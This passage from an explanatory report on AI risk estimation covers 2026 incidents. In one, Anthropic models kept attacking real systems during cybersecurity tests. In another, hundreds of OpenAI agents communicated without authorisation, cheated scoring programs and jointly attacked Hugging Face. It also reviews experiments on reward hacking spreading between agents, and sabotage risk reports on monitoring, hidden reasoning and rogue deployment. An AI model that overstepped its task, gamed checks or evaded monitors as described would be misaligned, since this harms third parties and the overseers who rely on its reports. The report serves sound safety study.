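In July, the internal research model's behaviour had seemed encouraging. It was the newest of the three models in that report and the only one to stop once it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

Resampling made it look more like luck that the model had stopped. When the researchers restarted the model just before it recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations.

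The implications for a longer run depend on the same distinction as SketchyBot's monthly risk. If the model has a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping every ten actions, it has a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. The timing of the original stop was then lucky, but the model would probably have stopped eventually. If instead something early in each continuation determines whether the model stops, it stops in 5.5% of continuations and never stops in the others. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Researchers could find out by extending the continuations in which the model didn't stop and checking whether the stopping rate per ten actions stays near 5.5% or falls towards zero.

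In another experiment, the researchers told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the test environment had failed. When they restarted it from the point where it discovered that its target was gone, it abandoned the task within four turns every time. A small change to the instructions could therefore have prevented this incident without any change to the model.

### How Anthropic revised its account

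The July report described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had received false information about their internet access, and in their written reasoning they often called the real internet a simulation. Anthropic took this to mean that the models had attacked real systems by mistake.

In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them. It now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could do harm.

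The best evidence of bias comes from showing separate copies of each model what the original had seen, one piece at a time. Copies of Mythos 5 judged 79% of the replies the original had received during the incident to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the original clearly described the reply that way after only 1% of its actions. For the internal model, in the period when it was debating the question, the figures were 66% and 31%. Both models could recognise the evidence, but they did so much less often in the middle of a task.

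This doesn't show that either model was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and found only weak hints in the models' internal signals that their stated confidence wasn't genuine. Järviniemi and colleagues reached a similar view of UK AISI's incident. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking the developer was simulated, and that all the clearly invalid reasons they found supported that conclusion.

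The change of explanation also affects which terms in the sum are large. If the models had made an honest mistake, good evidence that a target was real should have sharply lowered the conditional harm probability, leaving only confusing tests dangerous. For Mythos 5, fairly strong hints were not enough to stop it, so the dangerous circumstances include many in which a careful person would have stopped. An unambiguous statement did make the model abandon its original route, so these circumstances have limits.

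Anthropic didn't find a single root cause in training, but it now thinks that leaving out a set of practice tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually poor conduct. In these tasks, the only rewarded behaviour was to accept that the task was impossible. Anthropic had trained one version of the model with them and one without, and it released the version without them, which staff found more usable. Alignment tests had shown only a small difference between the two, within the usual variation between training runs.

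### What the tests had left out

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. In the sum, P(c) was zero for these circumstances during testing, so running more of the same tests would not have revealed the problem. Anthropic has since added such tests and expects that other gaps remain.

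The 82% figure has a different problem, because the replication was a simulation. In 76% of the runs where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it correctly treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it described the infrastructure as real but the people or organisations it met as bots or actors. The newer models did severe harm only when they had said that the environment was a simulation. Anthropic still finds this worrying, because a model that is willing to do harm in simulations will do real harm whenever it mistakes the real world for one. But it could make that mistake at a very different rate in real use.

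The auditor also adapted its scenarios to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. The closest thing to a check on them is UK AISI's rate of 21%, measured on the real internet. That is well below 82%, but only some of UK AISI's runs put the intended solution off limits.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the models, or from UK AISI, whose own test went wrong. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to its records and staff, initially for eight weeks, for an independent investigation. UK AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR does not appear to have published its findings on these incidents by early December 2026.

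## The attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of agents

In OpenAI's incident of July 2026, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face together, whereas each agent in Anthropic's incidents worked alone. The usual assumption that a failure in one use doesn't make failure in another more likely was therefore badly wrong in OpenAI's incident.

### Who took part and why

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a known software flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them communicated anyway, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which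 METR and the research group Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI's offices. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were probably all copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

When the attack began, 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them soon joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. Participation was about 20% until one agent showed that an attack could work, then rose within hours.

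The investigators had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning. All 100 had joined during the busiest hour, and most gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about, or reach, the program that would score their work | 97 |
| To find a solution to their task or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
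| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had given them the job | 25 |
| To reset the software they had to exploit | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents tried to trick the scoring program into passing them. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's version of the program lacked the check the agents were trying to get past, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

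Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent declined because it judged the attack malicious, and OpenAI describes others that withdrew. Neither account gives the number of agents that declined or withdrew. Fewer than a tenth of the 533 took no part, and some of those may simply have been busy with something else.

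### What the investigators couldn't find out

OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions and a period ending on 13 July. They excluded whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. They also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Anyone estimating a harm probability would want most of this information, because it concerns how many such events have occurred and how the risk varies with circumstances.

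Wijk and colleagues also couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI had closed to its own researchers as well. This meant they couldn't resample its runs, the way Anthropic resampled Claude's, to see whether an agent would still have joined if it had never read the other agents' messages. They used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report. Nearly all the transcripts came from agents that had used the board, so the investigators couldn't compare them with transcripts from the tens of thousands of agents that never did.

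### Seven hundred attackers, about one event

The exact number of agents launched isn't public. If it was 30,000, then 2.3% of all agents attacked, as did 58% of those that used the board and over 90% of those already established there. None of these percentages is the probability that another test like this one would end in an attack.

If the 700 agents had acted independently, they would count as 700 events, and a standard 95% confidence interval would extend only about 8% either side of the estimated rate. If the whole attack counts as one event, the interval for the expected number of events runs from 0.025 to 5.6, a 220-fold range.

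A per-agent rate is also misleading about what to expect. Suppose a developer repeatedly launches 533 agents. An attack starts in one launch out of ten, and 90% of the agents join it. In the other nine launches, no agents attack. The average rate is 9% per agent, but if agents attacked independently at that rate, about 48 would attack in a typical launch.

| | Agents act independently | Agents attack together or not at all |
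|---|---|---|
| Rate per agent | 9% | 9% |
| Launches with an attack | Practically all | 10% |
| Attackers in a launch with an attack | About 48 | About 480 |

Treating the agents as independent would make attacks seem far more common than they are, and far smaller.

Statisticians measure this loss of information with an effective sample size. Take n agents that each attack with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always do the same thing. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard derivation. The share of agents that attack has variance

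p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For independent agents this would be p(1 − p)/n, so the n correlated agents are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With n = 533 and ρ = 0.9, the result is 533/479.8, or about 1.1.

The 0.9 is only an illustration. Measuring the correlation requires comparing launches that had an attack with launches that didn't, so one launch isn't enough. But 0.9 is a reasonable value to try. In the invented example, ρ is 0.89, and whenever attacks are rare and agents join only if one has started, ρ is close to the share of agents that join.

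| Correlation ρ | What 533 agents are worth | Most that any number of agents can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 533 | No limit |
| 0.01 | 84 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between agents, which would be hard to notice, cuts the effective sample size by more than half. It also weakens the evidence from clean launches. If 533 agents finish a launch without attacking anyone, the rule of three puts the harm rate below 0.6% with 95% confidence, provided the agents count as independent trials. The upper bound rises to 95% if the whole launch counts as a single trial.

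### Copies that never meet

Agents can behave in correlated ways without any contact, because copies of one model share a disposition and often face the same circumstances. In this incident, many copies of the same model were stuck in much the same way. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

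Correlations between copies of a model can be very high, even on simple tasks. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models judge whether answers were correct, asking each model ten times about each answer. On one set of answers, the correlation between repeated judgements was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgements carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Using different models helps somewhat. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten different models gave as much information as about 3.5 independent judges. Marking answers is very different from attacking a company, so these correlations may not hold for the July agents.

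### Agents that influence each other

Communication between agents adds another kind of dependence, because one agent's message can change what another does. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it doubted whether it should run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes, and it did. Agents also dissuaded each other. One asked the board whether a tactic was acceptable and dropped the idea after another vetoed it.

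The two kinds of dependence overlap, because copies may share a tendency to follow one another. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams.

Participation may have jumped from 20% to over 90% because agents persuaded each other, or because hundreds of copies with the same goal took the same opportunity once one agent shared it. The incident alone can't show how much each factor contributed. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation), adds that agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. These agents may therefore have been more willing to join than a typical copy of the same model, in which case 90% is too high for agents in general.

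### Experiments on cheating that spreads

A researcher can separate influence from a shared disposition by choosing which agents see another agent misbehave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments that did this with a much milder offence. The experiments used 20,111 agents running on six commercial models, with about 80% on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task properly.

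Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% did.

Cheating could also rise without any example to copy. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents given neither that sentence nor a teammate's work. A sentence like this raises the rate for every copy that reads it, so their behaviour becomes correlated even if they never interact. Seeing examples of cheating had a further effect, which varied between models.

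| Model | No cheat visible | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

In all 84 runs where Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. This may not hold for Claude models in general, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

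There is evidence that an accepted cheat spreads both because it looks like permission and because it supplies a method that works. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Approval therefore matters, but most agents still copied the cheat without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw one of these cheats still cheated.

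Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest work of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads can depend heavily on the task.

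Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been accepted. In a separate experiment with small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat they saw had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

In most of these experiments, the researcher planted the first cheat, so they are better evidence of whether agents will copy a cheat than of whether they will start one. In a Google DeepMind study described in the newsletter Import AI (2026), the cheating began spontaneously. A hundred agents working on 71 mathematics problems had solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the scoring system. Within 27 minutes, the group had used it to get credit for the other 34.

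### Estimating the start and the spread

Two probabilities describe such an event better than a rate per agent does. One is the chance s that at least one agent in a launch starts an attack. The other is the chance f that each of the others joins once an attack has started. If one agent starts it, the expected number of attackers in a launch of n agents is

s × (1 + (n − 1)f).

The chance that at least one agent starts an attack depends on how many are launched together. If each agent independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of starting one, the chance that at least one does is 3% with 300 agents and 95% with 30,000. If agents start attacks for a shared reason, such as a badly designed task, the attacks will be concentrated in fewer launches and the 95% figure will be too high.

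To estimate s directly, researchers need many separate launches, and each launch counts as one trial however many agents it contains. Thirty launches without a start would give an upper bound on s of about 10%. The attack on Hugging Face happened only once, but the unauthorised communication that preceded it had started several times. Agents had been communicating without authorisation during training since May. OpenAI wiped an earlier board in early July, and agents set up new ones within days. The agent that founded the main board didn't know that another was already in use.

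Circumstances can change s a great deal. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

Researchers can estimate f with fewer launches by planting the start, as Vaid did. Claude Opus 5.5 showed no copying in 84 runs, which puts an upper bound of 3.6% on f if the runs were independent. But Vaid's groups of 84 usually consisted of six agents on each of 14 problems. If agents on the same problem had a correlation of 0.5, the 84 runs would provide only as much information as 24 independent runs, and the bound would be 12.5%.

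Safeguards can reduce either probability. In the invented example, where s is 10% and f is 90%, each launch produces about 48 attackers on average. Removing impossible tasks might halve s, which would halve both the number of attacks and the average number of attackers. Keeping agents properly isolated might instead cut f to 10%. Attacks would start just as often, but the average would fall to about five attackers. The harm might fall even further, because Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long it ran.

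## Risk reports that judge catastrophic risk without a rate

No AI agent has yet caused a catastrophe, so there are no events from which to calculate a rate per agent or per launch. Anthropic has instead begun to publish long arguments that end with a verdict in words. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, came out in October 2025 as practice for more dangerous models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that they called it a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because it sets out the risk as they see it and doesn't claim to meet a target set in advance.

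### Three claims about Claude Opus 4

In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) judged the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 "very low but not negligible". Sabotage risk here means the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's staff didn't think they understood the possible routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a probability. The verdict rests mainly on three claims:

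- Opus 4 is unreliable on complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It can't reliably hide what it is doing on complex tasks, even when someone tells it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next, though it might still do something clearly misaligned in a rare situation.

Anthropic supported the first claim by pointing to the model's obvious errors on long tasks, even in programming, where it had worked hardest on performance. To support the second, it gave the model a harmless main task and a secret harmful one. Opus 4 could not keep the secret task out of its written reasoning. For the third, Anthropic relied on monitoring and an audit of the model's behaviour. It also ran exercises in which auditors looked for flaws that colleagues had deliberately trained into other models.

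These claims are most reassuring about plans with many steps, because a clumsy model that thinks aloud will probably give itself away at one of them. Suppose people have a 20% chance of noticing each harmful act. A plan that needs 20 such acts has about a 1% chance of staying hidden, but a single act has an 80% chance. Anthropic accordingly found less reassurance about harm from one-off actions. It examined nine routes to catastrophe, including these five:

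| Route | How often the model must misbehave | Difficulty of each act | Reassurance from evidence about its goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing poor work throughout safety research | Often | Low | Strong |
| Distorting decisions in a major government | Often | Moderate | Strong |
| Corrupting later models' training data | Moderately often | Moderate | Strong |
| Sabotaging a few important experiments | Rarely | High | Moderate |
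| Leaking the developer's secrets | Rarely | Low | Moderate |

Anthropic was least able to rule out leaks, which were also the route furthest from direct catastrophic harm. In a small test, Opus 4 came across evidence of severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI company and leaked nothing in ten runs of each of 11 scenarios. If the 110 runs were independent, the upper bound on the leak rate in such scenarios is 2.7%. If runs of the same scenario always turn out the same way, the test amounts to only 11 trials and the bound is 24%.

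### METR's doubts

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk was low. It lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 before Anthropic revised the report. METR didn't think any of them changed the conclusion.

METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about what Opus 4 could hide. Anthropic had argued that the model would need to plan any deception in writing, where people could see it. METR replied that keeping quiet about a bad goal may not be a complex task. Training could make it a habit that needs no deliberation, much as people learn not to say certain things. METR thought Opus 4 might also recognise tests without written reasoning, which would make the audit of its behaviour weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed. METR's other significant objection was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged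 the difficulty of some routes to harm, such as corrupting training data.

METR also asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

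Despite these doubts, METR accepted the verdict partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited. Both reasons weaken as models become more capable.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) extended the assessment from one model to everything the company was running, focusing mostly on Claude Opus 4.6. Its argument about sabotage has four claims. The first is that, before any testing, a model Anthropic trains in its usual way in the near future is "relatively unlikely" to have dangerous, coherent goals, in wording that METR (2026) quotes from a separate report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, an examination of what training rewards, and its researchers' difficulty in producing subtly misaligned models on purpose.

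The second claim is that the alignment assessment found no such goals in Opus 4.6. The third is that the model couldn't have undermined that assessment, and the fourth is that it has limited ability to reason without writing its thoughts down or to complete long software tasks. Anthropic then considers how far security and monitoring restrict the model's opportunities, and again rates the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". In its review of the separate Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) found the evidence generally clear but objected to the strength of the reasoning in several places.

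The harm in these reports is partly an increase in the probability of a later catastrophe. Anthropic's example of serious sabotage is an act that makes a later global catastrophe at least 50% more likely. If the chance of that catastrophe would otherwise be 2%, such an act would raise it to at least 3%. If the chance of sabotage were one in 1,000, and the sabotage would raise the chance of catastrophe to 3%, the risk of sabotage would add one in 100,000 to the overall chance of catastrophe.

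*Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) described Claude Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model Anthropic had released, yet rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Mythos Preview was more capable, and people let it work with less supervision. Anthropic also gave less weight to its experience with earlier models, because the jump in ability was larger than those between previous releases.

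Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. It divides misalignment into three kinds, based on whether Anthropic knows about it and how widely it appears.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, and present in a wide range of situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
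| Unknown, and present only in particular situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

This time Anthropic judged the overall risk "low". It later attributed the change to increased uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post by the blogger thezvi, notes that Anthropic's individual claims still imply a "very low" risk, and that the company chose "low" out of caution. The post also objects to treating misalignment as less worrying if it appears only in particular situations, because a model might be misaligned only when it is confident nobody is testing it.

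### Means, motive and opportunity

In its own assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored them.

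METR sorted the evidence into *means* (the harmful actions the agents could take), *motive* (whether they might attempt them) and *opportunity* (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one that would be hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially in the following months, and planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

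This is compatible with Anthropic's judgment that the risk is "very low", because a small rogue deployment is much less serious than a catastrophe and "plausibly" doesn't mean "probably". Means, motive and opportunity help a detective choose between suspects after a crime, but when no crime has happened, they establish only that one is possible.

The companies couldn't veto METR's report, but each could redact its own private information and could have left the exercise without the public knowing. METR had less independence in its assessment of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review, although it removed nothing.

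### The verdict as a product

Anthropic's April update separates the chance that a model attempts something harmful from the chance that the attempt succeeds. An attempt in turn needs a disposition to do harm and a situation in which to act on it. For one model over one year, the risk is therefore

D × O × S,

where D is the credence that the model would attempt sabotage if it had a serious opportunity, O is the chance that such an opportunity arises during the year, and S is the chance that the attempt succeeds. (METR's "opportunity" is closer to S.) This assumes that a model with the disposition acts on its first opportunity, and that people withdraw it if it fails.

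An assessor might give each term a range. The figures below are invented.

| Term | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, harmful disposition | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |
| O, opportunity within the year | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| S, success given an attempt | 2% | 20% | 10 |
| Product | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 62 | 4,000 |

The three terms are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. If they are independent, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, there is a 90% chance that their product is between roughly one in 50,000 and one in 300. Disposition accounts for about three-quarters of the product's variance on that scale.

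Testing can narrow S much more easily. Researchers could tell the model to attempt the sabotage 200 times in a sealed copy of the company's systems. If ten attempts succeeded, a standard 95% interval for S would be 2.4% to 9.0%, and the full range for the product would shrink from 4,000-fold to about 1,500-fold. The estimate holds only if the model tries as hard in the test as it would in a real attempt. Operators can estimate O from records of agents' access, or reduce it by restricting that access. Reducing either O or S tenfold reduces the risk tenfold, whatever the value of D.

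A clean audit lowers the estimate of D but leaves it almost as uncertain. If the audit would catch half of all harmful dispositions, a clean result moves the range for D from 0.1–10% to about 0.05–5.3%, which still spans a factor of about 100. The detection rate is also uncertain. METR pointed out that the flaws in Anthropic's audit exercises were broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding them was weak evidence that auditors would find rarer or subtler ones.

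The terms may also depend on each other. Anthropic's first claim in August is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade the oversight Anthropic relies on. According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Suppose the claim has a 10% chance of being false, and that D is 5% and S is 40% if it is false, but 0.1% and 2% if it is true. The average D is then 0.59% and the average S is 5.8%, and their product is 0.034%. But the average of D × S is 0.20%, about six times as high, because a model that could fool the audit would also be more likely to succeed. Nearly all the risk in this example comes from the 10% chance that the claim is false.

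### Should the verdict be a number?

Advocates of probabilistic risk assessment want developers to publish numerical estimates. Words such as "low" can hide large disagreements, as "serious possibility" did among Sherman Kent's colleagues in 1951. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the move from "very low" to "low" means the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. Verbal ratings also can't be combined across companies or years. If "very low" means one in 10,000 a year, four companies with independent risks at that level have a combined risk of 0.4% over ten years. If it means one in 200, the combined risk is 18%.

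However, a published number can look like a measurement. Averaging the example above over its ranges gives a risk of about 0.07% a year, which resembles a pump's failure rate. If the assessor had set the top of the range for D at 1% instead of 10%, the average would have been 0.013%, and no experiment determined which was right. A figure like this is a credence, and its reliability depends on the reasons for the ranges.

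Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes reporting the evidence for and against a catastrophe separately. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes one.) Imagine a six-sided die on which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. *Belief* is the share of the die that you know favours a star, which is 1/6. *Plausibility* is everything you can't rule out, which is 4/6. A simple probability estimate is 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. Turning over a fourth side changes these figures as follows:

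| What you have seen | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star, two blanks | 1/6 | 1/3 | 4/6 |
| One star, three blanks | 1/6 | 1/4 | 3/6 |
| Two stars, two blanks | 2/6 | 1/2 | 4/6 |

The gap between Belief and Plausibility represents ignorance. It shrinks from three sides to two whichever face turns up, while the probability can rise or fall.

Lohn applies this to a group of forecasters who put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%. They might have had strong evidence both ways, with a Belief of 25% and a Plausibility of 25%. Or they might have known almost nothing, with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. A policymaker might commission research in the second case but would gain little from it in the first.

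METR's statement that agents "plausibly" had means, motive and opportunity is closer to a claim about Plausibility than about probability. Anthropic's change in August could also be a change in Plausibility. Suppose its evidence for a catastrophe stayed at 0.1% while its evidence against one fell from 95% to 80%. Belief would stay at 0.1%, but Plausibility would rise from 5% to 20%. Lohn's formula for probability, which divides the evidence for a catastrophe by the total evidence for and against, would rise only from 0.105% to 0.125%. A single number could therefore fail to show the increased uncertainty that Anthropic gave as its reason.

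Lohn's method still needs experts to estimate quantities nobody has measured, and the results depend heavily on how analysts interpret the experts' answers. In one example, two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the rest of their opinion is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is confidence that there will be no catastrophe, their combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the combination rule. Belief and Plausibility also don't settle what to do. If a model has a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 20%, someone deciding whether to run it still has to choose how much weight to give the gap between them.

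### What would show a verdict to be wrong

A catastrophe would be strong evidence against a verdict of "low" risk, but it would come too late to be useful, and years without one are weak evidence for the verdict. If one assessor puts the annual risk at 0.1% and another at 10%, a year without a catastrophe favours the first estimate by a likelihood ratio of only 1.11 to 1.

The steps in the argument are easier to test. Anthropic's claim that a model can't hide complex misbehaviour would be weakened if the model completed secret tasks without its monitors noticing. The claim about prior expectations would be weakened if small changes to ordinary training produced models with coherent, dangerous goals. A serious failure in use that the alignment assessment had missed would cast doubt on every conclusion that depends on that assessment.

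Anthropic has already had a failure of this last kind. It acknowledged in September that its cybersecurity incidents had revealed more severe misalignment than its pre-release tests had. Those incidents were far from catastrophic, so they don't refute a verdict about catastrophes, but they should make a clean assessment count for less. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that audits catch nine in ten severe problems, and otherwise thinks they catch three in ten. After one miss, the assessor should be only 36% sure of the higher figure. If a model has a 1% prior chance of a harmful disposition, a clean audit would have reduced that chance to 0.22% before the miss, but would reduce it only to 0.48% afterwards, leaving more than twice the risk.

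An assessor who had written down the 80% in advance would know how far to revise their judgment. In its review of the pilot, METR similarly asked Anthropic to identify which evidence, if different, would change its conclusion, and to make more predictions about its models' performance before testing them.
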